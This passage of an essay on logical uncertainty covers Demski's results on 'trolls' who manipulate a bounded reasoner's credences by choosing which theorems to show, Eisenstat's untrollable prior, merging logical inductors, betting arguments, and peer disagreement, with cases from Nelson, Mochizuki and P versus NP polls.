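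The simplest version, which Demski credits mainly to Scott Garrabrant, concerns a reasoner whose credences a program can compute. They respect "and", "or" and "not", and they give no theorem of PA probability 0. When Ann, who reasons this way, sees a proof of a theorem, she conditions on the theorem. Let X be any sentence to which she gives a credence strictly between 0 and 1. A troll who wants to lower that credence proceeds as follows:

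1. He looks for a theorem t to which Ann gives a credence of at most 1/2 on the assumption that X is true. Suppose there were none. Then, assuming X, she would give every theorem more than 1/2 and every refutable sentence less than 1/2. A program could use her credences to tell theorems from refutable sentences, and the self-referential sentence that defeats any decision program for theorems defeats this one too.
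2. He shows her a proof of "X implies t", which is a theorem because t is. This rules out the possibilities in which X is true and t is false, which make up at least half of her credence in X. It rules out nothing in which X is false, so the odds of X fall by at least half.
3. He repeats this with her new credences. If she began at 1/2, she is at 1/3 or lower after one theorem, at 1/5 or lower after two, and below 0.1% after ten.

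He raises her credence in X by doing the same with not-X. If X is independent of PA, no proof in PA will ever settle it, so he can keep moving her credence back and forth between nearly 0 and nearly 1 indefinitely.

The trick depends on his having a proof of t and keeping it to himself. Suppose Ann gives X and t a credence of 1/2 each and treats them as independent, so each of the four combinations of truth values has probability 1/4. Showing her that X implies t rules out the combination in which X is true and t is false, so her credence in X drops to 1/3. If he then proved t, this would also rule out the combination in which both are false, and her credence in X would return to 1/2.

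Demski compares this to learning about the Banach–Tarski paradox. The axiom of choice, a standard axiom of set theory, implies that one can cut a ball into finitely many pieces and reassemble them into two balls, each the same size as the original. This surprising consequence may lower someone's confidence in the axiom, just as t counts against X.

Two reasoners with the same prior can assign very different probabilities to a statement if they have met different trolls. They agree again once they exchange lists of the theorems they have seen, because conditioning on the same theorems gives the same result in any order. But the probability they agree on might be 1% this month and 99% the next. Demski worries less about actual trolls than about mathematicians who mislead themselves through their choice of what to prove next.

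### Löb's theorem and trust in proofs

Ann could instead condition on Prov(t), the fact that t has a proof, but to infer t from it she needs the assumption "if Prov(t), then t", which T may not prove. *Löb's theorem*, which the logician Martin Löb published in 1955, states that T proves "if Prov(S), then S" only if T already proves S. If T proves this conditional, then the theory T + not-S proves not-Prov(S), which amounts to the claim that T + not-S is consistent. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, T + not-S is therefore inconsistent, so T proves S.

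Someone who believes whatever has a proof in T holds a general principle that T does not prove. Demski models such a person with a logic called GLS, which combines Löb's theorem with the principle that whatever has a proof is true. He shows that conditioning on Prov(t) does not protect her from the troll, who can directly manipulate her credence that S has a proof.

A sentence is irrefutable if T does not refute it. The troll finds a theorem y such that Ann's probability that y is irrefutable, conditional on S having no proof, is at most 1/2. He then shows her that "not-S implies y" has a proof.

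- If S has a proof, this is no news, because T then proves that not-S implies anything at all.
- If S has no proof, it follows that y is irrefutable, because a refutation of y could be combined with the proof of "not-S implies y" to give a proof of S. So at least half of her credence that S has no proof disappears.

Ann's odds that S has a proof therefore at least double each time. The troll can make her almost certain that S has a proof when it has none. For some sentences, he can then lower her credence by a similar method and repeat the cycle forever.

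In *Questioning GLS-Coherence*, Demski later called GLS a highly questionable model of bounded rationality. But the simpler version of the result does not use GLS, so Ann is still vulnerable. The troll also doesn't have to be especially powerful. In *You Can't Beat a Troll by Predicting It*, Demski points out that a troll who cannot find theorems that halve the odds can use ones that have less effect.

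### A prior that resists trolls

Demski's *An Untrollable Mathematician* presents a prior, found by Sam Eisenstat, that no troll can exploit in this way. Ann imagines that nature announces true sentences one at a time. Nature draws each sentence at random from a fixed distribution μ, which gives every sentence positive probability, and discards any draw that contradicts the earlier announcements by the rules for "and", "or" and "not". Ann's credence in a sentence S is the probability that nature ever announces S. When someone proves a theorem to her, she conditions on nature having announced it at that point in the sequence, not just on its truth.

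As long as the announcements have not settled S, S could be the next sentence drawn. Her credence in S is therefore always at least μ(S) and, by the same reasoning, never more than 1 − μ(not-S). If μ(S) is 0.1, no sequence of theorems can lower her credence in S below 10% unless it refutes S.

Ann's credences also converge, even for a sentence S that nobody ever settles. When she imagines how the announcements will continue, she expects S or not-S to come up eventually. We can therefore choose a finite set of unsettled sentences, including S, that is large enough that S or not-S will almost certainly come up in her imagined continuation before any unsettled sentence outside the set. Eventually she has seen every announcement that will ever connect the sentences in this set. After that, a new theorem can affect her credence in S only through sentences that she expects to come up too late to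 matter, so her credence barely changes.

By the same argument, her limit depends only on which sentences she eventually sees, not on their order. So if Ann and Bob both use this prior with the same μ and eventually see all the theorems of T, they cannot have a lasting disagreement about Prov(S), even if different trolls show them the theorems in different orders. But they can disagree forever if they use different μ. For example, if Ann's μ gives 0.9 to Prov(S) and Bob's gives 0.9 to not-Prov(S), and S has no proof, then her probability for Prov(S) never falls below 90% and his never rises above 10%.

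The protection is weak for most sentences. The probabilities in μ add up to 1, so fewer than 100 sentences can have a probability above 0.01. A commenter on *An Untrollable Mathematician Illustrated* observes that a troll can therefore still cause large swings in all but finitely many sentences. The swings must eventually die down, but there is no guarantee of how soon.

Demski adds that the prior is "dumb" because someone who uses it does not look for patterns. She expects that if a general law holds, she will eventually be shown the law itself. She would learn little from watching Hardy verify one of Ramanujan's formulas after another, whereas a logical inductor would eventually assign a high probability to the next one.

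### Allowing for how the speaker chooses

If a friend shows you only the red balls from a ball pit, you should not conclude that most of the balls are red, at least if you know what your friend is doing. The usual Bayesian advice is to condition on the fact that a speaker chose to tell you something, and not only on what the speaker said. A cleverer prior than Eisenstat's might learn how Bob selects the theorems he shows and correct for it. Demski (2020) argues in *Thinking About Filtered Evidence Is (Very!) Hard* that a limited reasoner cannot do this in full. Ann would want to satisfy four conditions:

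- For any set of statements that a program can list, she gives some probability to the speaker listing exactly that set.
- She believes that the speaker is honest, so she is certain of any statement on the assumption that the speaker makes it.
- Her credences in a sentence and its negation never add up to more than 1.
- A program can compute her credences.

Demski claims that no Bayesian can meet all four conditions. By the first condition, Ann gives some probability to Bob listing the theorems of PA. Suppose he does so, following some program to which she gives positive probability. She rules out each rival hypothesis that predicts a different statement once Bob doesn't make that statement, so after finitely many statements she is more than 50% confident that he will list all the theorems and nothing else. She then gives more than 50% to each theorem being stated at some point and, since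 she believes he is honest, more than 50% to each theorem being true. By the third condition, she gives less than 50% to every refutable sentence. Her credences therefore separate theorems from refutable sentences, so no program can compute those credences.

This can happen even if Ann can easily predict each statement Bob will make next. She still cannot compute what she should believe now, given everything he will eventually say.

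Demski labels the result "Theorem(/Conjecture)" because he only sketches the proof, and readers disagreed about what it shows. One commenter blames the honesty condition, which covers everything Bob will ever say, and argues that Ann could more easily believe he will say nothing false in the next 1,000 steps. Another thinks the trouble comes from expecting Ann to know everything that follows from her hypothesis about Bob, and has little to do with honesty. Demski answers that a Bayesian cannot hold a hypothesis now and work out its consequences later, because if the hypothesis makes a statement certain, it does so immediately. He agrees, though, that the result is better understood as a limit on how far anyone could improve Eisenstat's prior.

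Logical inductors avoid the problem because their prices are guaranteed to satisfy the third condition only in the limit. An inductor receives each theorem with no record of who chose it or why, and traders profit from any resulting systematic mistake. Its prices converge whatever order the theorems arrive in, so a troll cannot make them swing back and forth forever. With Eisenstat's prior, the limit for an independent sentence is the same for every order, but the logical induction criterion does not require this.

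### Merging two inductors

Ann and Bob could also combine the methods behind their opinions. If both are inductors built with Garrabrant and colleagues' algorithm, those methods are the traders and their weights. Merging them takes less computation if Ann and Bob take only the traders that have done best in each market and work out their combined bets. This can go wrong because a trader may have a good record only because the others in its market traded badly.

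The more thorough method, which takes more computation, is to run a single new inductor that contains all of Ann's and Bob's traders, gives each trader the average of its two weights, and receives every theorem that either of them has seen. The result should also be a logical inductor, because the algorithm does not depend on a particular choice of weights. Averaging their prices, by contrast, can produce prices that a trader could exploit.

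Merging Ann's and Bob's inductors would settle their daily disagreements about new sentences in Ann's favour, because the merged inductor would include her slower traders, which can run long enough to calculate the price Bob's old program posts.

For a sentence that T never settles, merging replaces two opinions with one, but the new limit still depends on the weights. If Bob's prices are a reweighted version of Ann's, it would not help to choose the weights by checking which methods have done best on sentences that T has settled, in the hope that those methods are also good on the rest. If Ann's prices for settled sentences kept beating Bob's by some fixed margin, a trader could use them to bet against him and win without limit. No trader can exploit either of them this way, so neither will build up a record that gives the other a reason to defer.

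## Does a lasting disagreement show that someone is making a mistake?

If Ann's credence in Prov(S) stays at 20% and Bob's at 80%, one of them stays much further from the truth than the other, but that alone is not a mistake. Someone who gives a fair coin a 50% chance of heads has made no mistake if it lands tails. To show that Ann or Bob made a mistake, we need a standard that they could have met but didn't. The oldest proposed standard comes from betting.

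### Sure losses

A *Dutch book* is a set of bets that someone considers fair individually but that together guarantee her a loss. The important point is that logic guarantees the loss. The story usually includes a cunning bookmaker, but Christensen (2007), in *Does Murphy's Law Apply in Epistemology?*, remarks that the bookmaker adds only entertainment.

Suppose Ann's credence that S has a proof is 20% and Bob's is 80%, and each sells a ticket that pays $1 if S has a proof, at a price equal to their credence. If S has a proof, they have to pay in every logically possible state, so Ann is sure to lose 80 cents and Bob 20. If S has no proof, a bookmaker can sell them the tickets instead, and Ann is sure to lose 20 cents and Bob 80. They can avoid a sure loss only with a credence of exactly 1 if S has a proof, or exactly 0 if it doesn't. By this test, both are at fault because they don't know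 whether S has a proof, and they would be equally at fault if they agreed on 50%.

Even if S has no proof, T does not refute Prov(S). Buying a ticket is therefore a sure loss only if every true sentence of arithmetic must hold in every possible state.

Savage pointed out in 1967 that someone who bets on a remote digit of π would have to calculate it to comply with the theory, even if the calculation cost more than the prize. In *Rates of Incoherence and IP Theory (again!)*, Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane (2019) discuss two earlier answers to what they call Savage's challenge, which is to represent uncertainty so that a person can learn from mere thinking or computing. One answer, similar to Gaifman's, lets people have credences in some sentences without having them in every logical combination of those sentences. The other comes from I. J. Good, who imagined a statistician whose assistant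 hides from her which mathematical question a number answers. She can then treat the number like any other unknown quantity, but only by ignoring some of her evidence.

Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane prefer to measure how incoherent someone is. The *rate of incoherence* is the largest loss that a bookmaker can guarantee that person will suffer, as a share of the amount at stake. There are several ways to measure the stake. If we use the face value of the tickets and S has a proof, Ann's rate is 80% and Bob's is 20%. If a quick test raises Ann's credence to 0.5, her rate drops to 50%. A calculation can therefore improve her credences without making them perfect.

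Nobody can calculate these rates without knowing whether S has a proof, and if it has none, Ann has the lower rate. The measure is more useful for errors that Ann can find by herself. Suppose she sold $1 tickets on "S has a proof" for 30 cents and on "S has no proof" for 50 cents. A bookmaker could buy one of each for 80 cents and be certain to receive $1. Ann would lose 20 cents on tickets with a total face value of $2, a rate of 10%, and she could fix this without learning anything about S. Two inductors with limiting credences of 20% and 80% don't make this kind of error, because each inductor's limits obey the laws of probability.

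### A bet on whether S has a proof

Ann and Bob could also bet with each other. Suppose Bob buys a ticket from Ann for 50 cents, and she must pay him $1 if anyone ever finds a proof of S. Bob thinks the ticket is worth 80 cents and Ann thinks it is worth 20, so each expects to gain 30 cents.

If a third person holds the stakes, 50 cents from each, Ann should refuse the bet because she loses her 50 cents either way. If a proof of S appears, Bob collects the dollar. If S has no proof, Ann is right, but she can never claim the dollar.

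In *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable*, Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh (2024) describe a way round this for claims that can only be refuted. The person who backs such a claim receives money immediately and pays out if the claim is refuted. Ann would take Bob's 50 cents today and owe him $1 if a proof appeared.

Bob now has to worry about whether Ann, or her heirs, will be able to pay in some later century. She could deposit a dollar as a guarantee, but somebody has to receive the interest. If it builds up for Bob and no proof ever appears, Ann has given up a dollar for 50 cents. If Ann receives it, delay reduces the value of Bob's ticket. At 3% a year, a dollar due in a century is worth about 5 cents today. If both expect any proof to take about a century, the ticket is worth about 4 cents to Bob and 1 cent to Ann. Its price then depends as much on when people expect a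 proof as on whether they think one exists. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh make a similar complaint about real prediction markets, whose prices often end up reflecting whether people expect someone to prove a claim.

The two inductors that settle at 20% and 80% have nothing to bet about. Both end up assigning a probability of almost zero to anyone finding a proof within a trillion years, so both price the ticket at nearly nothing.

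### Games for harder claims

If S has a proof, a search will eventually find it, so Prov(S) is *verifiable* and "S has no proof" is *falsifiable*. Some claims about provability are neither, such as "for every number n, T proves that n has property P". Finding proofs for the first million numbers does not establish this claim, and failing to find one for the number 7 does not refute it.

An obvious way to settle a bet on such a claim is to check on day t whether it holds among the numbers up to t, but this can give the wrong answer. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh give the example of the claim that some number is at least as large as every number. This is false, but it is true among the numbers up to t, because t is the largest of them. They also prove that no computable payout rule converges to the right answer for every claim, once claims can be sufficiently complex.

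Their alternative adapts a game devised by the logician Jaakko Hintikka. In our example, a player called the Falsifier picks finitely many numbers. The Verifier answers with candidate proofs, and a calculation checks whether these prove that all the chosen numbers have property P. The winner gets $1, and the price of the claim is what traders will pay to play as the Verifier. A share in "some number has property P" is a financial option, because its owner may exchange it for the claim that at least one number on a finite list of her choice has P. A share in "every number has property P" obliges its owner to accept an exchange for the claim that every number on a finite list chosen by her opponent has P.

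Prices in this market converge, and no trader can make unlimited profits at limited risk. A claim's price goes to $1 if some program playing the Verifier can beat every program playing the Falsifier. But a claim can be true even if no program can win the game for it, and Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh acknowledge that they have no result about prices when neither side has a winning program.

In the game for Prov(S), the Verifier names finitely many candidate proofs. If S has no proof, she loses whichever ones she names, so by the theorem the price of Prov(S) should go to 0. So two markets of this kind could never have a lasting disagreement about provability, and by that standard Bob's 80% would be a mistake.

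However, the rules allow players to pass, so that slow programs have time to choose their moves. A Verifier without a proof could pass every day forever, and her opponent would never receive the dollar. The proof of the theorem does not seem to cover this case. A deadline would force her to move, but traders would then be forecasting whether someone finds a proof before the deadline.

### Making money from the pair

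Another argument treats the two disputants as a single bettor. Suppose a bookmaker buys a ticket on Prov(S) from Ann for 30 cents and sells it to Bob for 70 cents. The ticket pays a dollar if a proof appears, in which case the bookmaker passes Ann's dollar on to Bob. Ann and Bob together lose 40 cents whether or not a proof appears. One person who made both bets would clearly be incoherent.

But they are two people, and each expects to gain 10 cents. Neither has accepted a set of bets that is certain to lose them money. A dealer can make the same profit by buying a bicycle from someone who values it at $30 and selling it to someone who values it at $70, and this doesn't show that either valuation is irrational. Proofs, unlike bicycles, are not a matter of taste, so at least one of the two ticket prices must be far from what the ticket will pay. But this follows from the difference in prices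 alone, so the bookmaker's profit is no further evidence of a mistake.

The argument does show that Ann and Bob could do better by trading directly at 50 cents and keeping the bookmaker's 40 cents. If they made every deal that both found attractive, they would together behave like one person whose prior was a mixture of theirs, though neither would have to change an opinion.

The argument also assumes that they value the ticket differently, but both inductors consider it nearly worthless, so the bookmaker has no difference to exploit. No polynomial-time trader can exploit either inductor alone, either. Betting therefore gives no evidence that either is making a mistake.

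### One correct prior or many

The two inductors differ only in their priors, so whether one of them is mistaken may depend on whether there is a correct prior. According to *uniqueness*, a body of evidence supports exactly one credence in each claim. According to *permissivism*, reasonable people can sometimes draw different conclusions from the same evidence.

The philosopher James Franklin describes an older version of this dispute. John Maynard Keynes and Rudolf Carnap thought probability was an objective logical relation between sentences, a kind of "partial entailment". Subjective Bayesians think it measures a person's degree of belief, which only has to obey the laws of probability.

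Keynes's idea is hard to apply to provability. If S has a proof, the rules of T fully rather than partially entail that it does, so the only correct credence would be 1, as it is for agents who know every logical truth. To be useful to reasoners who know less, the relation would have to hold between a sentence and the calculations they have completed so far, and nobody has found a definition of it that others have had to accept. The universal inductors are one attempt, but there are many such inductors.

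The best argument for uniqueness is that Bob's credence is arbitrary. He reached 80% by multiplying part of Ann's distribution by 16. Multiplying it by 1/16 instead would have given him about 1.5%. He knows this, and he can't say why 16 was the better choice, so it is hard to see why he should trust the result.

A permissivist can answer that Ann's 20% is just as arbitrary, and so is 50%. Non-dogmatism rules out 0, so Bob needs some positive number, and the complaint doesn't help him choose one. He could report a range instead, but he would still have to choose its endpoints.

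This answer is strongest when the theorems of T are the only evidence, but people usually think they have more evidence than that. Most mathematicians believe that PA is consistent because its axioms seem true of the numbers they learned to count with. For someone who shares that impression, it would be odd to call credences of 1% and 99% in PA's consistency equally reasonable.

People disagree about whether any such evidence short of proof exists. In *The Scientific Case for P≠NP*, Aaronson reports an exchange with the physicist Luboš Motl, who gave the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unproved claim about prime numbers, a probability of 99.9%. But Motl also held that "partial evidence in discrete mathematics just cannot exist", because questions in that field are too haphazard for the answer to one to guide us on another. Aaronson finds this absurd.

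Provability induction supports Aaronson's view, at least for sequences of theorems that a program can quickly write down. Permissivism is much more plausible for a single sentence that T neither proves nor disproves, because reasoners get no feedback on it.

### Disagreeing with an equal

Even if two credences are both reasonable at first, it may be unreasonable to keep them after learning about the disagreement. Elga (2007) defends the *equal weight view* in *Reflection and Disagreement*, on which you should think you and another person are equally likely to be right if you considered them your peer before the dispute arose. A peer is someone you expect to be mistaken as often as you are when the two of you disagree.

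Suppose two friends judge a long series of horse races and never learn the official results. If, each time they disagree, one friend is 70% confident that she is right, then after 100 disagreements she should expect to have been right about 70 times. She would have convinced herself that she is the better judge just by comparing her verdicts with her friend's. Elga considers this absurd, and equally so for arguments about evidence.

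Under the exact rule, your probability of being right should equal the probability you would have assigned before reasoning about the disputed question, given the circumstances of the disagreement. If you work out that each person's share of a modest dinner is $28 and your friend says $280, you need not treat the two answers as equally likely, because you would have expected an answer that looks absurd to be wrong.

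The rule is sensible for temporary disagreements. If Ann and Bob multiply two large numbers by hand, get different answers and have equally good track records, neither should be much more confident than the other until they check the calculation.

It is less clear what the rule requires of the inductors at 20% and 80%. Bob's probability for S is no evidence about S, so Ann stays at 20% after learning it and thinks she is more likely than Bob to be right. She therefore does not consider him her peer about S in Elga's sense, even if he does as well as she does on every sentence that T proves or disproves.

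Elga accepts this kind of outcome in politics. A woman may regard her friend as clever and well informed, but if they also disagree about souls, rights and the treatment of dying infants, she will not expect the friend to be right about abortion. Elga uses this example to answer critics who say that the equal weight view would force people to suspend judgment on everything controversial. He argues that people mostly count as peers those who already agree with them on related questions.

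An opponent could object that Ann has not set aside her reasoning about S, as she was supposed to. If she sets aside the prior that led her to 20%, nothing favours her over Bob, and they should presumably both adopt a credence somewhere between their two. The permissivist's best reply is that Ann has no neutral position to adopt, because without a prior she has no credences at all, including credences about who is more likely to be right.

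The argument from the horse races doesn't help Elga here either. Ann and Bob have infinitely many disputes, but all of them come from the original one about S. Ann would be 80% confident that she had been right about S, and settling S would settle nearly all the other disputes, so she would not be collecting one apparent victory after another.

### Doubting a correct proof

Elga contrasts his view with the *right-reasons view*, on which a person who has in fact judged the evidence correctly may keep her opinion when a peer disagrees. The right-reasons view seems especially attractive if Ann has a correct proof of S, because a proof is the best evidence there could be and Bob's doubts do not make it any less correct.

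Christensen argues that she should still not be certain. In his example, someone proves a theorem after having coffee with a friend, then hears that the friend has been drugging people's coffee. The drug makes 99% of those who take it prone to reasoning errors that they don't notice. Even if she is among the immune 1% and her proof is correct, she would be irrational to remain fully confident. She could argue that the proof shows she has made no mistake, but people with faulty proofs could argue the same about theirs.

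Even without taking a drug, anyone who has made mistakes in a chequebook has some reason for this kind of doubt about a long proof. Christensen would not bet his house against a nickel that his proof was correct. For a house worth $400,000, that bet would be worthwhile only if the chance of an error were below one in eight million.

He concludes that three ideals conflict. Our credences should conform to logic, which requires certainty about every theorem. Our opinion of our own reliability should fit the evidence, and our confidence in a conclusion should reflect that opinion. A person who might have made a mistake cannot satisfy all three, even if she has made none. If Ann is 99% confident in a theorem, she falls short of the logical ideal, but she may be more reasonable than someone who is certain of it. Two people with the same correct proof can also reasonably differ in confidence if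 they have different records of past errors.

Some confident people can still be more reasonable than others. Christensen describes a good reasoner and a poor one who reach the same conclusion with the same confidence and have equal reason to doubt themselves. He considers the good reasoner's confidence more rational because her argument is sound. A permissivist can accept this and point out that his examples concern theorems, for which the logically correct probability is 1. If S has no proof, the theorems of T don't determine a correct probability between 20% and 80% that Ann or Bob could have missed.

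Computers can reduce self-doubt but not remove it. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, about 45% of them with code for Lean, a program that checks proofs line by line. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog by mathematicians who use Lean, reports that a sign error has already led to the retraction of three papers without such code. But Lean itself has had a bug that affected its soundness, and the post recommends further tests before anyone relies on AI-written code.

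### Nelson and the consistency of arithmetic

The best-known dispute of this kind concerns whether PA proves 0=1. Edward Nelson, a respected mathematician at Princeton, doubted that PA is consistent. He objected to its principle of induction because it allows formulas that refer to all the numbers. In his view, this presupposes that the number system is already complete, even though induction is supposed to help explain what the numbers are.

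In September 2011, Nelson announced a proof that PA is inconsistent. Terence Tao and Daniel Tausk independently found an error in it, and he withdrew the claim within days. The disagreement about the proof was brief, and it involved an ordinary mistake that Nelson admitted.

Nelson doubted PA until his death in 2014. If PA is consistent, as nearly all mathematicians believe, his dispute with them is a real example of a lasting disagreement, or as close to one as a human lifetime allows. A contradiction derived in PA would have ended it, but his opponents could offer only arguments whose premises he rejected. Gerhard Gentzen had proved PA consistent in 1936, but his proof used a form of induction that goes beyond PA, and someone who doubts ordinary induction has little reason to accept a stronger form.

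Mathematicians have worked with PA for more than a century without finding a contradiction. This is evidence against a short proof of 0=1, but almost no evidence against a proof too long for anyone to write. Most mathematicians presumably rely more on their sense that the axioms are true. Nelson did not share that sense, and his colleagues could consider him an excellent mathematician without considering him a peer on this question, as in Elga's political example. Nobody has shown from premises he accepted that he was wrong about PA.

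### Mochizuki and the abc conjecture

The abc conjecture is roughly that when whole numbers a, b and c have no common factor and a + b = c, c is rarely much larger than the product of the different primes that divide a, b or c. For 5 + 27 = 32, those primes are 2, 3 and 5, and their product is 30.

Shinichi Mochizuki of Kyoto University claimed in 2012 to have proved the abc conjecture, using a large theory of his own. Peter Scholze and Jakob Stix believe they have found a flaw that undermines both the proof and the theory. According to Spektrum's *Eine neue Geometrie*, most specialists regard the conjecture as still open and the theory as faulty, and hardly any of them want to discuss it any more. Benjamin Collas, a mathematician at Kyoto, is organising an international research year for 2027 and 2028 to bring people together on approaches to the wider field that do not depend on the disputed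 theory. He says the problem is partly social.

This disagreement has lasted for years, but in principle it is a passing one. Either the step that Scholze and Stix object to follows from what comes before it or it does not, so at least one side has made a mistake in the ordinary sense. A complete formal version of his proof that passed a reliable checker would settle the dispute in Mochizuki's favour, but failed attempts to write one would not prove him wrong, since he could say the translators had misunderstood the theory.

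Each side also doubts that the other has understood the central argument, which makes it hard for them to treat each other as peers. The dispute is about one text, so the abc conjecture may still be provable from the usual axioms of set theory even if Mochizuki's argument fails.

### P versus NP

P is the class of problems that a program can solve in polynomial time, and NP is the class of problems whose proposed solutions a program can check in polynomial time. Nobody has proved whether the two classes are the same. The computer scientist William Gasarch has polled researchers on this question three times, and he compares the results in *SIGACT News Complexity Theory Column 100* (Gasarch, 2019).

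| Poll | Respondents | P≠NP | P=NP | Independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2002 | 100 | 61 | 9 | 4 |
| 2012 | 152 | 126 | 12 | 5 |
| 2019 | 124 | 109 | 15 | 0 |

Gasarch assumes that "independent" means independent of the usual axioms of set theory. The share who answered "independent" fell from 4% to 3% and then to none, while the share who thought the classes were different rose from 61% to 83% and then 88%. Lipton (2024) reports in *Guess Which Way?* that 99% of experts thought the classes were different in 2019.

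The zero may exaggerate the change. In the first two polls, people wrote whatever they liked, but in 2019 they filled in an online form. Gasarch suspects that many felt obliged to choose one of the answers offered. One respondent, William Hoza, said he was optimistic that someone would eventually prove that P≠NP is unprovable. In *Is the P vs. NP problem ill-posed?*, Aaronson also accepts that the question might be independent, though he thinks it rather unlikely.

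The polls asked what is true, not what is provable. In 2019, 11 people said that nobody would ever resolve the question, which is compatible with either P=NP or P≠NP. Gasarch also asked those who believed P≠NP to imagine three experts telling them that someone had resolved the question, without saying which way. Of the 89 who answered, 17 said they would switch to P=NP. This could be consistent, because they may think that P≠NP is probably true but very hard to prove, whereas a single clever algorithm could show that P=NP.

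The figures also do not measure how much people's confidence differs, because someone who is 55% confident that P≠NP gives the same answer as someone who is 99% confident.

If the axioms of set theory prove or refute P≠NP, the disagreement about whether they prove it is temporary, even if it lasts for centuries. If they do neither, it could last for ever. The respondents cannot yet tell which kind of disagreement they are having, because the failure so far to find a proof or a refutation is consistent with both.
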